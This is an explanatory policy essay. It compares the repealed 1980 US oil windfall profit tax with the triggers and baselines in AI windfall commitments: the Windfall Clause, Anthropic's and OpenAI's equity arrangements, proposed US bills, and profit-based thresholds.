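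Congress had begun to cut back the tax long before then. Almost every tax law between 1980 and 1988 amended it, usually in small technical ways. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 made the biggest changes. It exempted independents' stripper oil, cut the rate on newly discovered oil, and gave royalty owners, who receive a share of a well's output without running it, a credit and then an exemption. The exemption covered their first two barrels a day from 1982 and their first three from 1985. Each change gave more people a reason to classify their oil carefully and gave officials another distinction to enforce.

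### Paperwork without revenue

The law counted anyone with a financial interest in a well as an oil producer, which made producers of about a million people, companies and institutions. About 18,000 operators ran the properties, and one property could have hundreds of part-owners. The operator had to determine the oil's tier and owners and report them to the buyer that withheld the tax. The IRS estimated that 800 to 900 businesses withheld the tax in 1980.

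Even the price of a barrel could be disputed. In 1983 oil companies were using three different methods to determine the removal price of some Sadlerochit oil, and the IRS issued several rulings before it settled the matter. The net income limitation, which capped the tax on barrels that were expensive to produce, often required corrections after buyers had withheld the tax. From 1980 to 1985 adjustments of all kinds reduced the tax by $5.9 billion, about 7%, according to Chung. In 1984 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, called the tax "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry".

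The industry estimated its compliance costs at $40 million to $50 million a year, and press reports put the IRS's costs at up to $15 million, according to Tax Notes' *The Windfall Profit Tax* (2005). The industry had an interest in a high estimate, but even if both figures are right, the combined cost was only about 0.3% of the $22 billion in revenue that the IRS recorded from the tax in fiscal 1982. In fiscal 1987 the IRS recorded $15 million, and the paperwork cost several times that amount.

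Producers had to file returns whether or not they owed anything. David Boren, a Democratic senator from Oklahoma, complained in 1988 that the accounting requirements were "needless" while nobody was collecting the tax.

Work on the tax also continued after repeal. In 1988 the IRS was pursuing several oil companies that it accused of understating the market price of their oil, and its claim against one, ARCO, could have passed $1 billion with interest and penalties, Lazzari notes. Refunds went on for years. Francis shows that in every year but one from 1990 to 1998, the government paid out more on old windfall tax cases than it collected, including $425 million in 1991.

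### The repeal

Reagan had promised to repeal the tax in his 1980 campaign, and members of Congress kept introducing bills to do it, but the bills failed while the tax was bringing in money. In 1984 the Treasury proposed repealing the tax in exchange for ending the industry's two largest tax breaks, the percentage depletion allowance, which let producers deduct a fixed share of their revenue, and the immediate deduction of many drilling costs. The 1986 tax reform left the windfall tax in place. Both chambers approved repeal in a 1986 bill to raise the debt limit, but the negotiators who reconciled the two versions took it out.

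By 1987 repeal was much easier to argue for, because the tax was raising almost nothing and the oil industry had lost about 130,000 jobs between the spring of 1985 and the spring of 1986. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to add repeal to a trade bill. The House passed the bill, including repeal, by 312 to 107 in April 1988, and Reagan signed the repeal into law on 23 August. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress would have repealed the tax if it had been raising significant money or seemed likely to.

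Supporters of repeal also argued that the tax made the country depend on foreign oil. Imports had jumped from 32% of American oil consumption in 1985 to nearly 38% in 1986. But the tax can hardly explain that jump, since producers owed almost no tax in 1986 and the Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax caused no loss of output that year. Lazzari wrote in 1987 that the tax was not increasing imports because nobody owed it. The fall in the oil price is a likelier cause of the jump.

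Those who wanted to keep the tax made four arguments. The first was the original case for the tax, that oil is a limited natural resource, that a cartel heavily influenced its price, and that the public should share in what companies earned from it beyond a reasonable return. Second, the industry's tax breaks kept its ordinary tax rates low, and the windfall tax helped make up for them. Third, the government had large budget deficits and could use the money if oil prices rose again. Fourth, the IRS had already written the regulations and built the system, so it made little sense to scrap a temporary tax with only a few years left.

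The last argument was right about the government's set-up costs, but it did not resolve Boren's complaint, because producers still had to file returns. Suspending the returns until the price of oil approached the base price would have done so without repealing the tax.

The third argument was soon tested when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and American crude rose from just over $16 a barrel at the start of July to nearly $32. Members of Congress talked of bringing the windfall tax back. Lazzari calculated that if oil stayed at $27 for a year, producers would take in about $30 billion more than before the crisis. The old tax, with base prices updated for inflation, would collect $2.2 billion of that, or $1.5 billion after subtracting lost income tax revenue. Lower base prices would have raised more, but Congress had taken the old ones largely from price controls, and by 1990 oil prices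 were no longer controlled.

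## How do today's AI commitments and proposals set their triggers?

AI has no stable price like that of a barrel of oil, so AI triggers use other measures, such as a company's annual profit, its share price, or the number of people out of work. The most detailed formula, the Windfall Function from the 2020 Windfall Clause proposal, uses profit, but no major AI company appears to have signed up to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead made commitments that depend partly on their share prices, while US political proposals would depend on a new law or on unemployment.

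### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function divides a company's annual profit before income tax by gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues sort the result into four brackets. The dollar amounts below use the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in 2025 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
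|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% |

The worked example is a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to produce $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

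The 20% bracket accounts for 95% of that payment. If the company had made $2.68 trillion, or 1% of gross world product, it would have owed only the $24.12 billion. A $5 trillion profit is less than twice as large, but the payment on it is twenty times as large, so payments under this trigger would be as hard to forecast as the oil tax was. The payment depends just as much on the size of the world economy, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that advanced AI could push gross world product above the forecast. If the economy reached $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would fall below the 1% line and the company would owe about $45 billion.

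They chose this shape with six goals in mind. Outsiders should be able to tell easily whether a company has paid what it owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to help with the problems that motivate the clause (adequacy). Companies should owe small sums well before they earn a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). A company should always be better off if it earns more (incentive alignment) and should be able to keep up with rivals that have not signed (competitiveness).

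The 1% bracket exists mainly to start payments early. It would raise little money, but it would give the distributors practice while the stakes were low, and a company that had paid for several years would struggle to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding. The 1% rate is roughly the share of profit that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly lower than the American corporate income tax rate.

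O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American directors could lawfully sign such a contract. Directors must act in their company's interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, courts ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable, using the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The payment in the example is just below that limit, and a company with higher profits would exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signed. They compare it to stock options, which can look modest when granted and enormous when an executive cashes them in. But this defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so a company that waits until it is rich may find the clause harder to justify to its shareholders.

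### Which companies would owe money under it

Almost no company would have owed anything under the function in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, but on the next page they wrote that no company was yet profitable enough to owe anything. The first statement fits the numbers better. Gross world product was about $85.8 trillion in 2018, so payments would have begun at $85.8 billion in profits. Aramco made about $111 billion after tax and roughly twice that before tax, so it would have owed a little over $1 billion. Apple, the second most profitable company, was well below the threshold.

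Several technology companies have since crossed the line. The figures below use a line of $117 billion and come from company accounts for financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026. Microsoft and Apple have each finished another financial year since the one shown.

| Company | Financial year ended | Profit before tax | Profit after tax | Payment under the Windfall Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
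| Alphabet | December 2025 | $159 billion | $132 billion | $420 million |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $141 billion | $120 billion | $240 million |
| Apple | September 2025 | $133 billion | $112 billion | $160 million |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $124 billion | $102 billion | $70 million |

The four companies together would have owed less than $1 billion on $557 billion of profit. Alphabet's profit would have to be more than seven times as large to reach the 20% bracket. Saudi Aramco also exceeds the threshold, even though it pays about half of its profit in tax.

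Apple and Microsoft cross the line only because the function uses profit before tax. On their after-tax profits, they would owe nothing. The 2020 proposal was imprecise about this distinction. It put Apple's profit at about 0.06% of gross world product, which is close to the after-tax figure, while Apple's profit before tax was about 0.085%. Apple was under the line in 2020 by either measure.

The list also includes companies that few people would describe as having an AI windfall, such as Apple, which earns most of its money from phones. Anthropic, which sells little except AI, would owe nothing. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, SmartAsset reports. Its net loss was about $104 billion, mainly because the recorded value of some of its financing changed.

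The same thing had happened on a smaller scale earlier in the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Those notes convert into shares, so the company's accounts show a larger debt when the shares are worth more. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Under a trigger based on profit before tax, the increase in Anthropic's value would have counted as a loss.

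A trigger based on the company's value would avoid that problem. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a version in which a company would issue new shares to a nonprofit once the company's profit or market value passed a certain level. The nonprofit would own part of the company's future profits, reducing the other shareholders' portion, and nobody would have to calculate a payment each year. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted something similar.

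### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, about a month before its shares went on sale to the public, Anthropic announced a fund to give away part of its stock. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and said its board could choose to add a further 2% each time the company's value rose by half from a starting level.

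Eight days later Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company must submit before selling shares to the public. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the filing with the announcement. When it filed, Anthropic had already put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, 5% of its total as of June, counting options and other rights to shares. The filing did not mention a stockholder vote, and Token Runner could not confirm whether one had taken place. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the fund's holding was worth about $70 billion.

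That 5% has no trigger. Anthropic gave the shares to the fund before the company had earned any windfall, and the fund keeps them whatever happens to the company's profits. Only the further 2% steps depend on a gain, which the filing defines more precisely than the announcement did. The first milestone is 50% above the $83 offering price and each later one is 50% above the one before, which puts the first three at $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. To reach a milestone, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the new shares must also be above it. A brief jump in the price would not count, and Anthropic cannot reach the first milestone before the spring of 2027.

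The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They would have to rise another 40% from that price to reach the first milestone. If they reached the third, the company would be worth around $5 trillion and the fund could own up to about 11% of it.

The announcement described the trigger as a rise in the company's value, but the filing uses the share price. If Anthropic sells new shares for $100 billion in cash, its total value rises by about $100 billion while each share is worth about the same as before. The share price is the better measure of a gain, because raising money from investors does not make existing owners richer.

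Unlike the oil tax's base price, the $83 baseline does not rise with inflation. A share gaining 7% a year, an ordinary stock market return, would pass the first milestone in about six years without any windfall.

If Anthropic passes a milestone, its board "may, in its discretion" issue "up to" 2%, so it could issue less or nothing. At the first milestone, 2% of the company would be worth roughly $45 billion.

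The board also controls the shares that the fund already has. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Until the board approves a separate governance structure, it decides how the fund distributes its money, and the fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. Anthropic says it avoided the usual charitable form to stay flexible, since the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, though Token Runner notes that the promise is not in the filing.

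Under the Windfall Clause, an outside distributor could sue a company that refused to pay, but Anthropic's fund could hardly sue its owner. The main check on Anthropic's board is who elects it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' special share controls the vote for the other three. Trustees without stock have less reason than ordinary shareholders to object to issuing new shares. They could still decide that the money would do more good inside the company, and nobody outside could overrule them.

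The fund's shares belong to a class that carries no general voting rights, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). They generally convert to voting shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. So the fund's size gives it no say over the company's decisions, including whether to add to the fund.

Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from its co-founders, who have pledged to donate 80% of their holdings, and from shares that employees pledge to give away, which Anthropic matches. About half of its employees take part. These pledges do not depend on a trigger either, though their value rises and falls with the share price.

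### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, ended an arrangement that had capped investors' returns, and gave ordinary shares to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls its business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% when the reorganisation closed, worth about $130 billion. This stake has no trigger, so the Foundation shares in every gain, whether or not it is a windfall.

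The trigger is in a separate warrant, a contractual right to receive shares in the future. The Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

As a simplified example, suppose a warrant gives its holder the right to buy 100 shares at $10 each, and the holder takes the gain in shares instead of paying cash. If the price is $10 or less on the day, the holder gets nothing. At $12.50 the gain is $250, which is worth 20 shares, and at $20 the gain is $1,000, which is worth 50. Because the number of shares increases gradually with the price, a one-dollar rise never costs OpenAI's other owners a sudden large sum, as it could with Anthropic's 2% steps.

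OpenAI's description does not give the number of shares the warrant covers. When the company announced the terms, Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that nobody could tell what "significant" meant. The Foundation's accounts listed $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, whoever valued them thought it had a good chance of paying out, or would pay a great deal if it did.

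The baseline is high but not unreasonable. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The October 2025 figures imply that OpenAI was then worth $500 billion, and it has since raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Because new investors' money accounts for some of that increase, the share price has risen less than the company's value. It would probably need to rise a little more than 10% a year from now on to reach the milestone.

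At the new valuation, 26% of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion. The Foundation's percentage is probably somewhat lower now, since selling new shares reduces the proportion that existing owners hold.

The warrant depends on a distant date, which will be October 2040 if its 15 years run from the reorganisation. That term is nearly twice as long as the oil windfall tax lasted. If OpenAI's shares were worth 20 times their original price in 2035 but nine times in 2040, the Foundation would receive no extra shares, although the company's owners could have sold at the peak. A gain like that could meet Anthropic's test, with its 90 days out of 120, within months.

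The warrant binds OpenAI in a way that Anthropic's milestones do not bind Anthropic, because the right belongs to the Foundation, a separate legal body, and the number of shares depends on the price and not on a vote by the company's board. But at the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI planned for one more to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In a dispute over the warrant, most of the people responsible for enforcing it would also be responsible for the company that had to honour it.

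Neither the Foundation's stake nor its warrant determines when the public benefits. In 2025 the Foundation made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, or about 0.02% of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. It may have given more since, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* set out an initial $25 billion commitment to areas that include health and curing diseases. A complete windfall commitment would need a second rule for when the recipient must spend what it has received.

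### Triggers set by law or by job losses

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own triggers. A government could instead require companies to hand over shares, as Senator Sanders's bill would do to build up its sovereign wealth fund. The law would impose this obligation whether or not a company had made a gain, so nobody would need to decide how much of its profit was a windfall. The public would own part of all the company's future profits. Nobody would need to value the company either, since 5% of its shares is 5% whether it is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion.

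The difficulty would shift to deciding which companies count as AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly do. It is harder to say whether the law should cover a chip maker, a cloud provider, or a bank that trains its own models, and each would have reason to argue that it should be exempt. Congress had an easier job with oil, because anyone who owned part of a producing well was a producer.

A company might also give the government shares without a law requiring it. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described this possibility in July. Such a gift would have no trigger, and its terms would be whatever the company and the government agreed.

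The bill to tax AI tokens instead ties the tax to unemployment, so the trigger depends on the public's loss rather than the company's gain. Unemployment has a practical advantage over profit as a trigger because government statisticians publish the rate every month and an AI company's accountants cannot change it. An unemployment trigger also directs money to the problem when it arises.

But unemployment has many causes. Suppose a law taxed tokens whenever the American unemployment rate was above 6%. The rate reached 10% in October 2009 after a financial crisis that had nothing to do with AI, and a similar crisis would trigger the tax. AI could also do serious harm without triggering it. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so they would leave out a translator who gave up and retired early. A narrower measure, such as jobs lost to AI, would fit the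 purpose better, but somebody would have to decide why each job had disappeared.

The tax itself would also be an excise, like the oil tax, so a company that was losing money would still owe it.

In October 2025, Anthropic also published a set of policy options for governments, many from outside economists, grouped by how badly AI might disrupt work. The options included job training for almost any scenario, taxes on tokens or computing power for moderate disruption, and sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI for the fastest changes. Anthropic presented these as ideas to explore, not promises. A government that adopted them would still have to choose a statistic to determine which scenario it was in.

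Anthropic's own fund instead has milestones that follow the share price, so a rise in unemployment would not add shares to it. The company does give the effects of AI on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address, and says it has already committed $200 million to studying and responding to those effects.

A rule based on gains could therefore trigger in a year when a rule based on harm does not, or the reverse. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition might push prices down until none of them made an unusual profit. Customers would get most of the benefit, and workers could still lose their jobs. The Windfall Function would then require no payment, and the share-price milestones might not be met. A tax tied to unemployment would take effect, but the companies would have little profit to pay it from. If instead one company made very large profits while unemployment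 stayed low, only the rules based on gains would apply.

### The triggers compared

| Commitment or proposal | What it measures | Baseline | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Annual profit before tax, as a share of gross world product | 0.1% for small payments, 1% for a windfall | Yes, by contract, but only on a company that signs |
| Anthropic's fund, first 5% | Nothing | None | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but to a company it owns |
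| Anthropic's fund, further steps of up to 2% | Share price, on at least 90 of 120 trading days | 50% above the $83 offering price, then 50% above each earlier milestone | No, the board decides |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, 26% in October 2025 | Nothing | None | Yes, the Foundation owns the shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | Share price after 15 years | More than ten times the starting price | Yes, by contract, for an undisclosed number of shares |
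| Sanders bill | No gain; the law itself requires the transfer of shares | None based on a gain | Only if Congress passes it |
| Token tax bill | Unemployment, with the tax falling on tokens | A level of unemployment | Only if Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's policy ideas | How badly AI disrupts work | Broad scenarios | No |

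## What can serve as the baseline when AI has no base price?

Congress could give oil a base price because a barrel is a standard good, it sells for roughly one price worldwide, and the government had a record of its price before the boom. Tokens, the units in which companies bill for AI, meet none of these conditions, so an AI trigger needs another baseline. The main candidates are a company's past profit, a normal return on its capital, a fixed profit margin, a share of world output, and the company's market value. The same company in the same year can have no windfall under one of these baselines and a windfall equal to its entire profit under another.

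### Why a price works for oil

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Ro Khanna proposed companion bills in response to the jump in oil prices after war with Iran broke out in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026) revives the 2022 bill of the same title, with the 2025 average price of $69 as its new baseline. It would apply to companies that produce and import more than 300,000 barrels a day.

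Representative Brad Sherman's *Iran War Oil Crisis Windfall Profits Tax Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would take everything above $75 a barrel from companies that handle more than 100,000 barrels a day. Its benchmark is West Texas Intermediate, the main American grade. The tax would end once the president declared the hostilities over, the Strait of Hormuz fully reopened, and the price fell below $75.

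Under Sherman's bill, anyone could calculate the tax on a barrel of oil from published prices. *Trump says oil companies are ‘making too much money.’* (Besedeš, 2026) puts it at $9, using July's average price of $84. The $9 is probably a little high, because $84 was the price of Brent, and West Texas Intermediate usually sells for a few dollars less.

The 1980 law started from the price each producer had received for its own oil. The 2026 bills apply one published benchmark to every barrel, so a company could not lower its tax by reporting a lower sale price. It could not move the benchmark much either. AP's *Lawmakers propose taxing the war profits of major oil producers* (2026) notes that Exxon and Chevron do not set the price of American oil. That price had swung between $68 and $115 a barrel by the end of July. Under Sherman's bill, there would be no tax on a barrel when the price was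 $68, and a $40 tax when it was $115.

Neither bill looks at profit. Their sponsors accept that in exchange for a baseline that nobody can dispute.

### Why a token has no base price

Traders keep oil prices around the world close together by buying oil where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more. They cannot do this with tokens because, as Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, customers use tokens up as they buy them and so cannot store or resell them. Du also notes that tokens from different models differ enormously in quality. In March 2026 the price of a million input tokens (the text a customer sends to a model) ranged from $0.01 to $150.

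Even a single model has several prices. In late September, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens (the text a model writes) for GPT-6 Astra. The price was $25 for customers who could wait, $100 for those who wanted a fast reply, and $150 for a fast reply in a very long conversation. OpenAI sets all of these prices, so a trigger based on them would depend on numbers that the paying company controls.

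The models also change too quickly to have a useful price history. The table follows one OpenAI product line, Sol, over five months. The prices up to September come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and the November prices come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
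|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary discount | $4 | $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

If Congress had fixed a base price for Sol in June, it would have chosen $30 for output. By November the price had fallen to $10, and three newer versions had come out. The input price of Luna, OpenAI's cheapest line, fell even faster, from $1 to $0.10 in under three months. Du found that the price of cheap models halved about every 13 months, with a lot of scatter, while the prices of flagship models followed no steady trend.

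Statisticians have a standard method, first developed for computers, for measuring price changes in products whose quality also changes. They estimate how much buyers pay for quality, then calculate how the price would have changed if quality had stayed the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) applied this method to AI, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token of constant quality fell by about 40% a year. The simpler method of following each model's own price from month to month showed a fall of only 7% a year. It missed most of the change because companies in that period rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead released better ones at similar prices.

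Under a 1980-style tax, that gap would change how much a company owed. Suppose a law had set a base price of $10 per million tokens in January 2025 and adjusted it each month by an AI price index. By July 2026 the adjusted base price would have been about $9.00 with the simple index and $4.65 with Zhu's. A company charging $7 would have had no windfall under the simple index and a windfall of about $2.35 per million tokens under Zhu's.

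Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks go into the scale. Six of them showed signs that some models had seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one common statistical correction it cut the estimated fall in price from 53% a year to 30%. A company and a tax authority could therefore agree on how the models rank but disagree about how far apart they are, and the size of the tax would depend on that gap.

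Other researchers measure the cost of reaching a given score on a test, instead of the cost of a token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict one another, but they give a drafter no single number to put in a contract.

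The amount of work done per token also varies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, but Newsroom America reports that the new model scored higher on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Customers care about the cost of the work, and the token price showed only a small part of the drop in that cost.

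### Profit can rise while the price falls

Even a perfect price index would not measure AI windfall profits. When oil rose from $13 to $30 a barrel, it cost about as much to produce as before, so most of the increase was profit. But AI companies can become much more profitable while charging less.

Suppose a company sells 10 trillion tokens in a year at $10 per million, and each million costs it $8 to produce. Its revenue is $100 million and its profit is $20 million. The next year it finds a way to run its models that lowers its cost to $2 per million. It cuts the price to $5, and customers buy 100 trillion tokens. Its revenue is now $500 million and its profit is $300 million. Profit has grown fifteenfold, but the oil formula with a base price of $10 would show no windfall because the price has fallen below the base.

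In data that Woolf cites from the software company Vercel, the average cost of a token in October 2026 was 43% of its April level, but total spending had gone up. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI credited its September price cuts to cheaper ways of running its models. Woolf also credits competition, since customers can switch models easily and rivals have been matching each other's cuts. Competition would pass the savings on to customers and leave little profit, so the price alone cannot show whether the company or its customers kept the gain.

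An AI trigger therefore has to start from profit or from the company's value. Profit is harder to measure than the price of a barrel of oil, and someone still has to decide how much profit is ordinary.

### One company, five baselines

This example uses a hypothetical AI company with annual revenue of $200 billion, annual profit of $60 billion and $300 billion of capital, the money investors have tied up in the business. It lost money in earlier years, so its average past profit is negative. The world economy produces $120 trillion a year. For the last row, investors value the company at $1.5 trillion.

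| Baseline | Where the line falls | Amount above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Average past profit, with losses counted as zero | $0 | $60 billion |
| 10% return on capital | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 10% profit margin | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.1% of world output | $120 billion | Nothing |
| Company value of $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $500 billion of value |

At a 20% rate, the four profit-based baselines would lead to payments of $12 billion, $6 billion, $8 billion and nothing for the same company with the same accounts. The payments differ because each baseline reflects a different view of how much a company should keep before it has to share.

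### Past profit

The United States taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. Under the Second Revenue Act of 1940, a company could use 95% of its average profit from 1936 to 1939 as its baseline. The idea was that profits far above the peacetime level probably came from the war.

The European Union used a similar test in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. Fossil fuel companies owed at least 33% of any profit above 120% of their 2018 to 2021 average. A company that had averaged €10 billion and then made €20 billion owed at least €2.64 billion, which is 33% of the €8 billion above its €12 billion threshold. Besedeš reports that the levy raised €26.15 billion. It was quick to set up because tax authorities already had the profit figures and did not have to value oil fields.

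This baseline works less well for the invented company. The EU rules counted a negative average as zero, and an AI trigger would need to do the same. Otherwise an average loss of $10 billion would set the threshold at minus $12 billion, and a company that made $60 billion would have a windfall of $72 billion. But counting the average as zero removes the 20% allowance, because 120% of zero is zero. The company would owe money on its first dollar of profit, before its investors had recovered their earlier losses. An established rival that had averaged $50 billion and then made the same $60 billion would owe nothing.

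Past profit is a more useful baseline for established technology companies. Alphabet's profit before tax averaged about $92 billion a year from 2021 to 2024, by its accounts. In 2025 it made $159 billion, about $49 billion more than 120% of that average. At the EU's 33% rate it would have owed about $16 billion on that excess, against $420 million under the Windfall Function. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, but it captures a large change that the Windfall Function mostly misses.

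The base years need to come before the boom, but they go out of date, because the trigger would eventually be comparing a company with a business it no longer resembled. If the trigger used the last four years instead, a company with very high but steady profits would stop having a windfall after a few years, because those profits would have become its baseline.

American lawmakers also had to set baselines for young companies. The 1940 act let a company use 8% of its invested capital as its baseline instead of its past profit. The invented company would choose capital, which would put its baseline at $24 billion and its excess at $36 billion. In 1942 Congress expanded relief for companies whose base years were a poor guide to normal earnings, including some that had recently started. Officials were still working through those claims years after the war.

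### A normal return on capital

If the baseline is a normal return, the profit above it comes closest to what people usually mean by a windfall, because it excludes the profit that investors need. If a normal return is 10%, the invented company's investors need $30 billion a year, and the other $30 billion of its profit is a windfall.

Besedeš names Australia's petroleum resource rent tax and Norway's special petroleum tax as the closest working examples. Under both, companies deduct all their costs, including exploration and investment, plus a normal return, before they owe anything. Australia also lets companies carry unused costs forward with interest, which would help an AI company with years of losses. Suppose the invented company's $300 billion leaves out $25 billion that it lost last year. If the company carries that loss forward at 10%, the loss becomes $27.5 billion, and the windfall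 falls from $30 billion to $2.5 billion.

The difficulty is choosing the rate. A 15% return would halve the windfall to $15 billion, and a 20% return would eliminate it. The company has good reason to ask for a high rate, because many AI ventures could fail. If investors put $300 billion into each of two companies, expecting one to collapse but not knowing which, a 10% return on the whole $600 billion would be $60 billion a year. The survivor would have to earn all of that for the investors as a group to make a normal return. Yet half of its profit would look like a windfall to someone who counted only the $300 billion invested in the survivor.

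Drafters could set the rate of return before anyone knows which companies will survive, and include an allowance for the risk of failure. The rate would be imperfect, but a company that accepted 15% in 2026 could hardly argue in 2035 that it had needed 25%.

Capital is also harder to measure for an AI company than for an oil company, which has wells, pipelines and platforms. An AI company's most valuable assets may be its trained models and its researchers' knowledge, which its accounts often leave out. Congress faced an early version of this problem in 1942, when it also allowed relief for some companies that earned much of their income from intangible assets the law did not count as capital. If the invented company's accounts left out $100 billion of research, its capital would be $200 billion, its normal return $20 billion and its windfall $40 billion.

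The windfall also depends on whether a company owns or rents its computers. A company that rents its data centres may have much less capital than one that owns them, even if it does the same work. If a renter had only $50 billion of capital and also made $60 billion after paying its rent, its windfall would be $55 billion. Some of that might be fair, because its investors have put up less money. But the company may also have signed contracts to rent computers for many years, which expose it to risk that the capital figure leaves out.

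### A fixed profit margin

A margin is profit as a percentage of revenue. If the law treats a 10% margin as ordinary, $20 billion of profit on the invented company's $200 billion of revenue counts as ordinary, and the other $40 billion is a windfall. The calculation needs only the company's revenue and profit for one year, so nobody has to look up old profits or value any assets.

The United States used this approach for military contracts under the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, which required companies that built naval ships and aircraft to repay any profit above 10% of the contract price. The OECD's plan to reallocate some of the taxes on very large multinational companies also uses a 10% margin.

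But the margin investors need varies between businesses. A supermarket with a 3% margin can be a good investment because it sells its stock many times a year and needs little capital for each dollar of sales. An AI company needs a higher margin because it has to buy expensive computers and replace them often. The invented company's investors need $30 billion for a 10% return, but a 10% margin protects only $20 billion. The remaining $10 billion would count as a windfall even though it is part of the normal return.

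A fixed margin can also miss a windfall. A company with revenue of $1 trillion and a 9% margin would make $90 billion and be counted as having no windfall, even if it had needed only $100 billion of capital. A fixed margin is best as a fallback for companies whose capital nobody can value, with the percentage set for AI companies rather than borrowed from military contracts.

### A share of world output

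The Windfall Clause proposal uses this baseline, and its first payments start at 0.1% of gross world product. In a $120 trillion world economy that is $120 billion, so the invented company would have to double its profit before it owed anything, even if its investors were already making twice what they needed.

That result fits a proposal meant only for extreme gains. It is also an advantage for a voluntary promise, because a company can sign years ahead without worrying that a good year will cost it much. The threshold would be far too high for a government that wanted to tax the gains AI companies are already making.

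The baseline also applies to each company separately. Ten AI companies that each made $100 billion would together make $1 trillion, more than 0.8% of a $120 trillion economy, and none of them would pay. A single company that made $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion under the Windfall Function. This difference may be reasonable if the main worry is one company becoming too powerful. It makes less sense if the aim is to help people who lost their jobs, since they would be just as badly off whether ten companies or one made the money.

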